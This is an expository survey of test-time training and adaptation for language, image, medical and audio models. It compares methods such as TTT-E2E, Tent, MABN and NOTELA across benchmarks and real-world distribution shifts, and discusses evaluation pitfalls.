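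### Learning from the text while reading it

A model can train on a document without questions or answers by predicting each word from the ones before it. Tandon and colleagues' TTT-E2E (end-to-end) method uses this to replace part of a transformer's memory. Full attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so the computation per token grows with the length of the text. TTT-E2E restricts attention to about the latest 8,000 tokens and uses updated weights to retain some information from the earlier ones.

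The inner loop works through the document in batches of b = 1,000 tokens. For batch i it predicts every token, records the losses ℓ_t, and takes one gradient step on their average:

W_i = W_{i−1} − η (1/b) Σ_{t in batch i} ∇ℓ_t(W_{i−1}).

The model predicts each batch before it learns from it, so the inner training loss is also an honest test loss. During pre-training, the outer loop adjusts the initial weights W₀ to minimise the same quantity over a whole document of T tokens:

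L(W₀) = (1/T) Σ_i Σ_{t in batch i} ℓ_t(W_{i−1}).

TTT-E2E passes the gradient back through all the updates, which for a text of 128,000 tokens means 127 steps. Ordinary training would ignore the updates and use W₀ in place of W_{i−1} for every batch. TTT-E2E treats each document as its own task, and its outer loss measures the model's performance throughout the document. MAML needs a collection of small labelled datasets and measures only the loss after adaptation.

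Tandon and colleagues update only the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network, because updating the attention layers made the outer loop unstable. In a network of 24 blocks, updating the last one or three gave too little storage to keep up with full attention on long texts. Updating the last six was enough, and updating 12 did no better.

The experiments compared a 3-billion-parameter TTT-E2E model with six alternatives of the same size, including full attention, a sliding window alone, and several recurrent designs. At 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E had the lowest loss, and its lead over full attention was about the same as on shorter texts. It also processed the text 2.7 times as fast as full attention. The sliding window without updates had the highest loss.

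TTT-E2E had a slightly lower loss than the standard transformer. In a 760-million-parameter model at 8,000 tokens, the loss was 2.805 with TTT-E2E and 2.827 with the standard transformer. This difference of 0.022 means that TTT-E2E gave the correct token a probability about 2% higher on average.

The main drawback of TTT-E2E is its training speed. Because training requires computing gradients of gradients, it took 3.4 times as long as full attention at 8,000 tokens, the length used for most pre-training. At 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E trained 1.2 times as fast as full attention.

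### Lower loss without recall

Predicting the next word well does not require the model to remember details. Tandon and colleagues hid a pass-key in long texts and asked their models to repeat it. The last column of the table gives the share of the text that fits inside the 8,000-token window:

| Length of text (tokens) | Full attention | Sliding window alone | TTT-E2E | Share inside the window |
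|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 16,000 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 50% |
| 32,000 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 25% |
| 64,000 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 13% |
| 128,000 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 6% |

TTT-E2E retrieved the key about as often as the key fell inside the attention window, so the updates stored no usable information about it. Full attention is therefore a better choice for finding an exact clause in a long contract, even though it is slower.

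Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, found the same gap between next-word prediction and retrieval in models not specially trained for test-time updates. The method takes one gradient step for every 128 tokens, keeps a 2,000-token window, and resets the weights after each document. On 98 old books, it lowered the next-word loss of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on every book, by 7% on average. But when Saka cut the context of a 4-billion-parameter model to the window, its score on a retrieval test with 16,000-token texts dropped from 0.81 to 0.18, and updating on the whole text left it at 0.18. Saka's explanation is that the gradient steps teach the model a document's vocabulary and style. Saka also states that TTT-E2E improves retrieval, but the pass-key results contradict this.

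Training facts into the weights had side effects. Saka trained a model on 30 facts, one after another, with 20 passes over each. Its score on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 86.5% to 48.5%, mainly because many answers no longer ended with the required marker.

Training a model to reproduce the answers it gives with a rule in its prompt worked much better than training it on the text of the rule. Saka put a rule for classifying triples of numbers in a model's prompt, had it label new cases, and then trained it to reproduce those labels without the rule. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the trained model scored 0.83, compared with 0.84 when the rule was in the prompt. Training on the sentence that states the rule left the model at 0.50, even though it could recite the sentence perfectly.

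*EASE-TTT* (2026) reports a similar contrast for questions about long documents. The method selects the passages most likely to contain the answer. Training the model's attention to focus on these passages within the full document gave a score of 36.6 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, compared with 30.5 for ordinary next-word training on the passages alone. The advantage was smaller on two other question sets, at 2.2 and 0.9 points. As with rotation prediction, the update helps to the extent that its loss resembles the user's task.

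### What the meta-learned start adds

No large-scale experiment isolates the contribution of TTT-E2E's meta-learned initialisation. Tandon and colleagues tested the version without meta-learning only in a two-block network with its attention layers removed, on texts of 128 tokens. In that test, updating from a conventionally trained initialisation did slightly better than not updating, and updating from the meta-learned initialisation came close to full attention. Without attention layers, the updates were the network's only memory, which probably enlarged their effect. The experiments at 128,000 tokens compare a model that has both the meta-learned initialisation and the updates with models that have neither.

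TTT-E2E already has a lower loss than full attention before its first update, when the two do identical calculations and differ only in their weights. Tandon and colleagues suggest that this is because an ordinary model has to be ready for every position in a long text, while TTT-E2E's initial weights have to suit only the first batch, since later updates will prepare it for the rest. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, point out that the gap in loss at each position then stays roughly constant over the first 8,000 tokens. This is indirect evidence that the updates do not teach the model much about the document in that range, since the gap should grow if they did.

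Part of the benefit therefore comes from a better initialisation, not from learning from the text. With MT3 on images, by contrast, meta-training made the unadapted model worse, and the update had to make up for it. On longer texts the updates clearly help, because the sliding window alone falls behind as the text grows and TTT-E2E does not.

Lee and colleagues also object that the comparison is unequal in memory. They estimate that at 8,000 tokens the 3-billion-parameter model needs 52% more memory than a standard transformer, because its updated weights occupy about 1.3 gigabytes for each text on top of 2.5 gigabytes of stored attention values. The objection does not hold for long texts, because at 128,000 tokens full attention would have to store about 40 gigabytes, while TTT-E2E still needs roughly 3.8.

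Saka's experiment shows, at a larger scale, that updates can lower loss from a conventional start, without meta-learning. On 20 of the books, the 1.7-billion-parameter model had a loss of 3.093 with a 2,000-token window, 3.091 with the full 32,000 tokens in context, and 2.922 with the short window plus updates. The updating pass took 1.34 to 1.49 times as long as a frozen one.

But the comparison with full context overstates the benefit of the updates, because this model gained almost nothing from the additional 30,000 tokens. Tandon and colleagues also fine-tuned all their models on books, whereas the Qwen model was given text in an unfamiliar style and had more to gain from adapting. The gains in the two studies are not directly comparable, and neither study tested both starting points on the same large network.

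The gain also depends on the architecture. Two models that use linear attention in most of their layers gained less than 1% from Saka's updates. This is consistent with the proof by Liu and colleagues that a broad class of test-time training layers amounts to linear attention, since a linear-attention model already adjusts an internal memory as it reads.

*Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) uses a meta-learned initialisation for reasoning. The model makes several attempts at a problem, then takes a few gradient steps on them using LoRA. The outer loop trains the initial weights so that the updated model can combine those attempts into one final solution.

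### A learned update without gradients

Lee and colleagues pursue the same goal with a different method, which uses about as much compute at prediction time as plain in-context learning. After every 256 tokens, their transformer goes back over the finished passage one or more times to refine its key-value cache, a step they call "sleep". Training optimises the whole procedure, so the model learns how to revise its cache and does not need an inner loss or a gradient step at test time.

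On recent code repositories, a 1.2-billion-parameter model with one extra pass over each passage matched the loss of an ordinary model while using 2.1 times less context. With three extra passes, it used 2.4 times less. Prediction took less than 3% longer with one extra pass and 8% longer with three. Training computation grows roughly in proportion to the total number of passes, so training with three extra passes takes about four times as much computation as training with none.

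The advantage appears only as the text accumulates. On tasks that fit within the first 256 tokens, the four-pass model averaged 58.6% and the ordinary model 59.0%. Lee and colleagues suggest that TTT-E2E's lead does not grow in the same way because its update rule is fixed in advance as gradient descent on next-word loss, which may be a poor way to learn from a few examples.

### Specialisation on familiar inputs

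In the cases so far, updating helped because the prompt contained something new. In *Specialization After Generalization*, Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025) ask why updating also helps on inputs much like the training data, when the update uses only examples the model was already trained on. They argue that even very large models lack the capacity to fit everything at once, citing as evidence that larger models still do better. An update lets the model neglect knowledge irrelevant to the current input and represent the relevant part more accurately.

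Their method finds the training examples most similar to a test input and fine-tunes on them, with their labels. For image classification it uses 50 neighbours and trains only the last layer:

| Data | Ordinary classifier | Updated for each test image | Ten of the updated classifiers, tested on all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.57% | 99.01% | 36.38% |
| ImageNet | 78.33% | 79.39% | 77.04% |

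Updating a classifier for one image improves it on that image but makes it worse on images in general. The effect is large on MNIST, where the updates remove almost a third of the errors, but each updated classifier fails on most other digits.

The theory assumes that a network represents each concept, such as "striped" or "metallic", as a direction in its feature space. There are far more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. A single final layer has to give every concept the right weight at once, and the overlaps interfere. Suppose there are d₁ concepts and only d₂ dimensions. In a simple case that Hübotter and colleagues construct, the error of the best global layer is

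1 − d₂/d₁,

on a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1. With 4,096 concepts and 512 dimensions, this is 0.875.

Near any one input, few concepts matter. If s of them are active and the method trains on k neighbours whose labels have noise variance σ², the error of the local layer is at most of order

σ² s ln(d₁/s)/k.

Doubling the number of concepts to 8,192 raises the global error to 0.94, which is close to useless, but raises the local bound by only about 12% when s = 16. The bound assumes that k is small enough for the neighbours to share the same few concepts. A larger neighbourhood reduces noise but eventually brings in irrelevant concepts, and Hübotter and colleagues found that an intermediate size worked best on ImageNet.

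They checked the assumption about concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents features by activating a few concepts from a large dictionary. About 180 concepts were active in at least one of the 50 neighbours of an ImageNet image, but a local classifier restricted to about 40 of them reached 72.6% accuracy, the same as a local classifier trained on the ordinary features. The global classifiers reached 71.3% to 71.5%.

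The scaling experiments partly support the account. On MNIST, ImageNet and a large collection of text, updated models made fewer errors than fixed ones of the same size, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. For text, Hübotter and colleagues took one gradient step on each of 50 similar passages from a training set of 210 million. They tested fixed Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters but updated only those with up to seven billion, the largest they could update on their graphics card. The experiments did not test whether a useful gap remains in much larger models.

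The method also needs a searchable set of labelled training data. Rotation prediction, which uses only the test image, gained almost nothing on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Specialisation explains how updates can help without distribution shift, but it seems to require the labelled neighbours.

### A meta-learned prompt that did not transfer

Many users of a language model cannot change its weights. A developer who wants to adapt such a model to individual people might meta-learn an instruction instead. *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (Byrne, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) treats each user as a task. Following a shared instruction, a frozen 30-billion-parameter Qwen model reads a user's past choices and writes a short profile that guides its predictions for that user. An automatic procedure repeatedly rewrites the instruction and keeps the versions that work best across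 the training users.

The optimised instruction was tested on 200 new users in each of two benchmarks, one on sorting items into categories and one on predicting ratings. The handwritten instruction that the optimisation started from scored slightly higher on both. On ratings, showing the model some of the user's past ratings reduced the average error by 0.175 points more than the optimised profiles did.

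A further control suggests why. Byrne and colleagues repeated the optimisation with scrambled histories, so that each user's profile came from someone else's choices. If the procedure had been learning how to adapt to a person, accuracy should have dropped sharply. Validation accuracy with the correct histories was only 3.3 points higher (95% confidence interval −5.0 to 11.7), and the difference on ratings was also close to zero. In the ARM experiments on images, by contrast, removing the grouping by writer or corruption eliminated the benefit of ARM's learned adaptation, which shows that those models had been using the grouping.

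The interval is wide enough to include a moderate effect, and the procedure chose its instruction using only 30 validation users. Validation accuracy on the category task was about nine points higher than accuracy on new users, which suggests overfitting. The study changes only the instructions of one frozen model, so it provides little evidence about meta-learned weights such as TTT-E2E's. Its results do show that developers should compare a meta-learned method with its starting point and with a scrambled version before concluding that it has learned to adapt.

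### Updates on a checkable reward

Byrne and colleagues contrast their objective, an average over many users, with methods that get a verifiable signal on each problem. In mathematics or programming, a computer can check a proof or run a program, and the result can serve as a reward for reinforcement learning at test time. A simple version samples several attempts, gives each a reward r of 1 or 0, and moves the parameters along

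average of (r − r̄) ∇ ln p(attempt),

where r̄ is the average reward. This raises the probability of attempts that passed and lowers that of the others. The signal comes from the real goal, so it avoids the bias of a substitute loss such as entropy.

Its weakness is that hard problems may provide no signal. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal and the update is zero. With a success rate of one in a thousand, 16 attempts have a 1.6% chance of including a success. On an easier version of the problem with a success rate of one in five, the chance is 97%.

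AlphaProof is Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems in a formal language. According to Tandon and colleagues, it prompts a language model to generate a curriculum of simpler problems related to the test problem, then trains on them with reinforcement learning. With this method it reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A 2025 method by Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues also uses reinforcement learning, but it selects problems close to the test problem from existing training data. Tandon and colleagues describe this method as effective for reasoning tasks.

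A checkable reward also lets the user generate many answers with the fixed model and keep one that passes, which takes less compute than updating the model. In the coding experiments described earlier, this did far better than updating. Updating is more likely to be worth the extra compute on problems that the fixed model almost never solves, where further attempts would also fail.

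## Tests on shifts that arise in practice

Most of the image results come from corruption benchmarks, which damage the pictures but keep the objects and the mix of classes fixed. Moving to a new hospital may change the scanner, the patients and the frequency of each disease all at once. Unlike corrupted copies of a single test set, data from new sites and periods can therefore show how well a method works when several kinds of shift occur together, and how much its results vary between real sites.

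### Images that change over the years

Schirmer and colleagues ran the same methods on both kinds of shift. Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2024), in *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models*, used three datasets that change over time. Yearbook contains portraits of American high school students, with 1930–1969 for training and 1970–2013 for testing. EVIS contains web images of electronic products and vehicles, and its models train on 2009–2011 and face images from up to nine years later. FMoW-Time contains satellite images of 62 kinds of land use. Its split into training and test years comes from *Wild-Time* (2022), a benchmark of natural change over time. ImageNetV2 is a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set. The table gives accuracy with shuffled images:

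| Method | Yearbook | EVIS | FMoW-Time | ImageNetV2 | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 81.3% | 56.6% | 68.9% | 63.2% | 73.5% |
| Re-estimated normalisation | 84.5% | 45.7% | 67.6% | 62.7% | 85.4% |
| Tent | 84.5% | 45.7% | 67.9% | 63.0% | 87.6% |
| T3A | 83.5% | 57.6% | 66.8% | 62.9% | 74.9% |
| STAD | 85.5% | 56.7% | 68.9% | 62.4% | 77.0% |

Tent gained 14.1 points on the synthetic corruptions and 3.2 on Yearbook, but lost accuracy on the other three datasets. It also lost 1.5 points on CIFAR-10.1, where rotation-based updates had gained slightly. On EVIS, the whole loss came from re-estimating the normalisation statistics, plausibly because phones and cars changed in design over those years and a channel's mean and variance contain little information about a new shape.

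Schirmer and colleagues' method, STAD, changes only the last layer. It assumes that the features of each class drift slowly, and tracks their centres from one unlabelled batch to the next. STAD did little harm, but it helped little on the natural shifts other than Yearbook.

On FMoW-Time, the order of the images mattered more than the choice of method. When Schirmer and colleagues sorted the images by class, Tent's accuracy fell to 10.2%, while STAD's rose to 86.3%. LAME, which adjusts only the outputs for the current batch, reached 83.1%. If neighbouring images share a class, a method can use its confident predictions to resolve uncertain ones. Neither STAD nor LAME beat the fixed model on shuffled images, so their gains came from the sorting and would shrink in a less ordered stream.

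### New cameras, hospitals and regions

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten datasets whose shifts come from real differences between places, times and groups of people. Wu, Chi and colleagues (2023) used five of them to test MABN, a hybrid with an unlabelled inner loop and a labelled outer loop, in *Test-Time Domain Adaptation by Learning Domain-Aware Batch Normalization*.

MABN first trains jointly on classification and BYOL, the self-supervised loss that MT3 also uses. It then meta-trains only the scales and shifts of the batch-normalisation layers. Each inner step uses unlabelled images from one training site, and the outer loss uses other, labelled images from the same site. At a new site, MABN updates once on a few unlabelled images (12 for camera traps, 32 for the other datasets) and uses the adapted model for all data from that site.

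The table compares it with ordinary training and with two versions of ARM, the earlier meta-learning method that adapts to a group of inputs. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all animal species, so rare species count as much as common ones.

| Method | Camera traps at new sites (macro F1) | Tissue from a new hospital (accuracy) | Cells from new laboratory runs (accuracy) | Satellite images, worst region (accuracy) | Wealth estimates, worst group (correlation) |
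|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, fixed | 31.0 | 70.3% | 29.9% | 32.3% | 0.45 |
| ARM-BN | 23.7 | 87.2% | 31.2% | 24.6% | 0.49 |
| ARM-LL | 27.4 | 84.2% | 24.3% | 22.1% | 0.41 |
| MABN | 38.3 | 92.4% | 32.7% | 36.6% | 0.56 |

On the hospital data, ARM-BN gained 16.9 points over ordinary training and ARM-LL gained 13.9, but both did worse than ordinary training on camera traps and satellite images. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, which alters every image from a hospital in a similar way, while the two classes stay the same. A new camera also brings a different mix of animals. MABN beat ordinary training on all five datasets, but its gain on satellite images was confined to the weaker regions, and its average accuracy there was 53.2%, compared with 53.0% for ordinary training.

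Wu and colleagues also ran all four combinations of training and updating on the camera traps. The table gives accuracy, with macro F1 in brackets:

| Training | No update | One update per camera |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 70.5% (33.2) | 71.1% (33.9) |
| Meta-training | 74.7% (36.8) | 78.4% (38.3) |

The update added 0.6 points of accuracy after joint training and 3.7 after meta-training, which agrees with the MT3 result that meta-training makes an unlabelled update more useful. Meta-training also improved the unadapted model by 4.2 points, whereas in MT3 it made the unadapted model worse. Some of that improvement may come from extra training, because meta-training lasts ten epochs (passes through the data) and no control model was given ten epochs of ordinary training instead.

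In a further test, the model classified images from each camera using the parameters that MABN had adapted for a different camera. Accuracy fell to 72.4%, below the 74.7% that the meta-trained model reached with no update. The updates therefore carry information specific to each site.

A stronger source model reduces the advantage. In *Proposal2Adapter*, Kamakshidasan, Tang and Tasdizen (2026) fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/16 image encoder on the camera traps and reached a macro F1 of 35.2 without any adaptation, the same score as L2C, an earlier adaptation method for the same network. Their own method reached 39.2. It trains a small network that takes a few unlabelled images from a new camera and produces LoRA weights for that camera in one forward pass, so it needs no gradient steps at test time. With four images, it reached about 97% of its score with 16. In a separate experiment, adding 1,264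 labelled cameras to the 212 in the official training set raised the score further, which fits the earlier evidence that meta-learners need many training tasks.

### Tissue images from several hospitals

The gain of about 20 points on hospital tissue does not appear in every study. In *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology*, Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues (2026) adapted five networks to images from five hospitals and to a separate collection of bowel tissue, in 2,958 runs. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which for two classes is the probability that a randomly chosen tumour image scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Tent, SAR and CoTTA raised the AUC by an average of 0.001. Re-estimated normalisation lowered it by 0.016, and T3A lowered it by 0.134.

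The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement. Suppose a new stain raises the scores of normal images from 0.1 to 0.6, while tumour images stay at 0.9. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model calls everything a tumour, and accuracy on a balanced set drops to 50%. The AUC stays at 1 because every tumour image still scores higher than every normal one. Adaptation that corrects for the stain would restore accuracy without changing the AUC. The source models also differed, and in three of the five networks adaptation could update only a few normalisation layers and the classifier.

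Bahumanya and colleagues found 54 runs in which the AUC moved by less than 0.02 but calibration error rose by more than 0.05. All but three used LAME or T3A. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed these failures, which matter because doctors may rely on the model's confidence to decide which images to check.

### Heart scans: an average of zero

Outlining organs in a scan shows the effect of an update in more detail, because the outline can improve in one place and get worse in another. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Should This Case Be Adapted?*, tested updates on 230 heart MRI scans from a scanner manufacturer not represented in the training data. The source model was nnU-Net, a widely used network for this task.

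The adaptation method is close to an episodic version of Tent. It takes up to four entropy-minimisation steps on each scan, with a penalty that keeps the adapted parameters near their source values.

To measure harm, Wang, Li and colleagues compare the outlines before and after the update:

1. Mark every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) whose label changed.
2. Group adjoining changed voxels into regions, and ignore regions smaller than 16 voxels.
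3. Call a region harmful if the adapted model makes more errors in it than the source model did.
4. Divide the volume of the harmful regions by the total changed volume.

If an update changes 1,000 voxels, in regions of 500, 300 and 200, and only the 300-voxel region gets worse, the harmful share is 0.30. The measure does not depend on how many voxels changed, so small and large edits can have the same score. It is zero when there are no edits.

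The table gives the harmful share and the Dice score (overlap with the correct outline) for each number of steps. It also covers 93 prostate scans from several hospitals.

| Steps | Heart: harmful share | Heart: Dice | Prostate: harmful share | Prostate: Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.849 | 0 | 0.738 |
| 1 | 0.186 | 0.851 | 0.242 | 0.752 |
| 2 | 0.164 | 0.850 | 0.211 | 0.753 |
| 3 | 0.129 | 0.850 | 0.171 | 0.751 |
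| 4 | 0.177 | 0.849 | 0.262 | 0.746 |

Three steps gave the lowest harmful share among the adapted models on both sets, but a user could not have known that in advance. Choosing the number of steps on a separate set of 20 labelled heart scans would have given two, and choosing it on 23 labelled prostate scans would have given one.

After four steps, the average Dice score of the heart scans had changed by +0.00006, with a 95% interval from −0.0012 to +0.0014. Yet 58.7% of the scans got worse, by 0.005 on average, and 41.3% got better, by 0.007. The two groups cancel:

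0.413 × 0.007 − 0.587 × 0.005 ≈ 0.

The interval describes uncertainty about the average, not the spread between patients. With ten times as many scans it would be much narrower, but more than half the patients could still have worse outlines.

The 58.7% counts any decrease, however small, and a loss of 0.005 from a score of 0.849 may not matter to a doctor. With 230 scans, its margin of error runs from about 52% to 65%. The changes were larger on the prostate scans. Four steps raised the scores of 51.6% of them by an average of 0.046 and lowered the rest by about 0.03.

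#### Deciding which scans to adapt

Wang, Li and colleagues found that the pattern of an update's edits can warn of harm without labels. Updates that change many separate regions are more often harmful than those that move a single boundary. On the heart scans, the number of changed regions had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the harmful share, compared with 0.03 for the model's entropy and 0.15 for the size of the gradient.

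The method sorts the heart scans into three groups by a related signal, the share of the scan that changed after one step. Scans with little change get three steps. Those in the middle get two, and the method then moves the parameters halfway back to the source model's. For scans with the most change, it restores the source model. The thresholds come from the 20 calibration scans.

| Heart scans | Worse than source | Better than source | Harmful share | Dice |
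|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps on every scan | 58.7% | 41.3% | 0.177 | 0.849 |
| Sorted by the signal | 20.0% | 23.5% | 0.013 | 0.849 |

The sorting rule returned 56.5% of the scans to their original outlines, so most of the reduction came from adapting less. Never adapting would have given the same average Dice score and no harmful edits. Wang, Li and colleagues reply that nobody knows in advance which set of scans will gain nothing from adaptation. But on the prostate scans, one step on every scan raised the Dice score from 0.738 to 0.752, while sorting raised it only to 0.739.

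The signal also had a narrower use than its correlation suggests, since none of the signals Wang, Li and colleagues tested could predict whether a scan's Dice score would fall. On a third dataset, Prostate158, the sorting rule cut the harmful share from 0.228 to 0.139, but restoring the same number of scans at random did about as well. The researchers had seen the heart test scans while designing the rule, so they advise readers to expect a reduction of about 40%, as on the prostate data, and to treat the 90% reduction on heart scans as specific to that dataset.

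### Birdsong

Audio tests show how far a method's record on images carries over to another kind of data. Boudiaf, Denton and colleagues (2023), in *In Search for a Generalizable Method for Source Free Domain Adaptation*, trained a classifier on recordings aimed at single birds, covering 10,932 species. They then applied it to microphones left running outdoors, which pick up several birds at once along with wind and rain. Each method adapted to 75% of the unlabelled recordings from a site and faced a test on the rest. The scores are mean average precision, which is higher when the model ranks the species that are present above the others:

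| Site | Fixed model | Tent | Pseudo-labelling | NOTELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Nevada | 56.2 | 50.0 | 62.8 | 66.0 |
| Powdermill | 50.9 | 46.6 | 57.8 | 62.0 |
| Hawai'i | 51.8 | 32.4 | 28.0 | 65.5 |
| Caples | 48.7 | 43.7 | 54.0 | 58.5 |
| SSW | 53.0 | 20.2 | 38.6 | 67.1 |
| Colombia | 46.6 | 45.7 | 47.6 | 50.6 |

In tests by Boudiaf and colleagues, Tent did worse than the fixed model on bird recordings from all six sites, although it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 56.7% to 82.7%. It did worse on the recordings partly because each one can contain any number of species, including none, so the model makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each species. A confident "no" for every species has almost zero entropy, and the adapted model drifted towards that answer. Even when the researchers kept only recordings with one bird and made the model choose one species, Tent lost accuracy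 at four of the six sites.

Pseudo-labelling trains the model on its own most likely answers. NOTELA does this while randomly switching off parts of the network, and it also pushes recordings with similar features towards the same labels. It improved on the fixed model at every site, so adaptation without labels can work under natural shifts. However, its developers designed it after seeing the other methods fail on this kind of data.

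### Speech in background noise

Shao, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Test-time Adaptation for Audio Classification under Background Noise*, tested adaptation on spoken digits (AudioMNIST) and short spoken words (SpeechCommands). They mixed in recordings of a running tap, an exercise bike and someone washing dishes. The noises are real but were added by formula, so the test falls between a corruption benchmark and speech recorded in a noisy kitchen. AudioMNIST also has a natural shift, since the training speakers have German accents and the test speakers include people with other accents.

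Each method used its own source model, converting the sound into an image of its frequencies over time. For test-time training, Shao and colleagues replaced rotation with a task that suits sound, predicting whether a clip had been shifted earlier, later or not at all. CoNMix is a transformer method that adapts to the whole test set for many passes before predicting. The table gives error rates before and after adaptation with the running tap at 3 decibels, where the speech has about twice the power of the noise:

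| Test set | Tent | Test-time training | CoNMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioMNIST | 71.2% → 28.8% | 85.2% → 80.1% | 71.9% → 12.8% |
| SpeechCommands, standard split | 43.5% → 82.1% | 13.8% → 16.9% | 19.0% → 12.2% |
| SpeechCommands, random split | 41.1% → 29.0% | 15.6% → 18.5% | 18.5% → 12.4% |

Tent more than halved the error on AudioMNIST but nearly doubled it on the standard split of SpeechCommands. Re-estimating the normalisation statistics alone was enough to cause this increase, raising the error on that split from 43.4% to 86.0%. Shao and colleagues attribute the different result on the random split to a difference in the data distribution. Batches with few different words would also raise the error, as sorted images did in earlier experiments.

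Test-time training raised the error on both versions of SpeechCommands. Before adaptation, its source model did much better on them than Tent's, so anyone comparing only the error rates after adaptation would credit the update with an advantage that came from the original training. CoNMix helped throughout, but it needed the whole test set in advance.

### Settings chosen with labels

Test labels influenced many of these results before any adaptation began. Shao and colleagues changed CoNMix's loss separately for each dataset after an ablation showed that the original version raised the error on SpeechCommands. Schirmer and colleagues searched over settings for every competing method and reported the best. Tent's failures on EVIS and FMoW-Time are more convincing as a result, because it failed even after tuning, but a user would need good luck or labels to match the gains on Yearbook.

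The choice of optimiser can determine whether Tent helps. *Few-Shot Adaptation of Pre-Trained Networks for Domain Shift* (2022) reports results for Tent on the WILDS hospital data with two optimisers. Accuracy was 91.4% with stochastic gradient descent and 64.1% with Adam, compared with 70.3% for the source model. On the camera-trap data, neither version beat the source model's macro F1 of 31.0, and Adam reduced it to 18.3.

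Tuning settings on a different shift, as *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* recommends, avoids using the target's labels but does not always work. Boudiaf and colleagues ran about 200 experiments per method on one of seven birdsong sites and applied the best settings to the other six. Pseudo-labelling gained 8.2 points on the site used for tuning but lost 23.8 points in Hawai'i with the same settings.

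### Small samples, late labels and systems in use

Medical test sets are often too small to settle which method is best. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared 20 methods on seven types of medical image in *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* and found that no family of methods was best throughout. Several methods got much worse when hospitals or devices differed greatly. The target sets included 60 brain scans and 20 liver scans. With 20 scans, one scan changes the share of improved cases by five percentage points, and a 50% share has a margin of error of about 22 points either way.

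A hospital would also have to wait to learn whether updating helps. Benchmarks come with the correct outlines, but in a hospital a specialist has to draw them, perhaps weeks after the scan and only for some patients. If an update made 58.7% of scans worse, as in the heart study, the hospital would need to compare results with and without the update on about 130 labelled scans before the margin of error excluded an even split between better and worse. An online method would keep changing in the meantime, so the comparison would apply to a model no longer in use.

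The studies in this section replayed stored data or, for robots, used a simulator, and none followed an adapting model in daily use in a hospital, on a robot or on a phone. Kamakshidasan and colleagues generated LoRA weights for a robot-control model from images of one demonstration. The simulated robot completed 17.9% of one set of unfamiliar tasks with these weights, compared with 4.2% with conventionally trained LoRA weights. The brain-stimulation study in macaques tested its forecasts on recorded sessions, and Tempora simulated its arrival times. Wang, Li and colleagues say that clinical use of their method would first require a prospective trial, calibration at each site and regulatory clearance.
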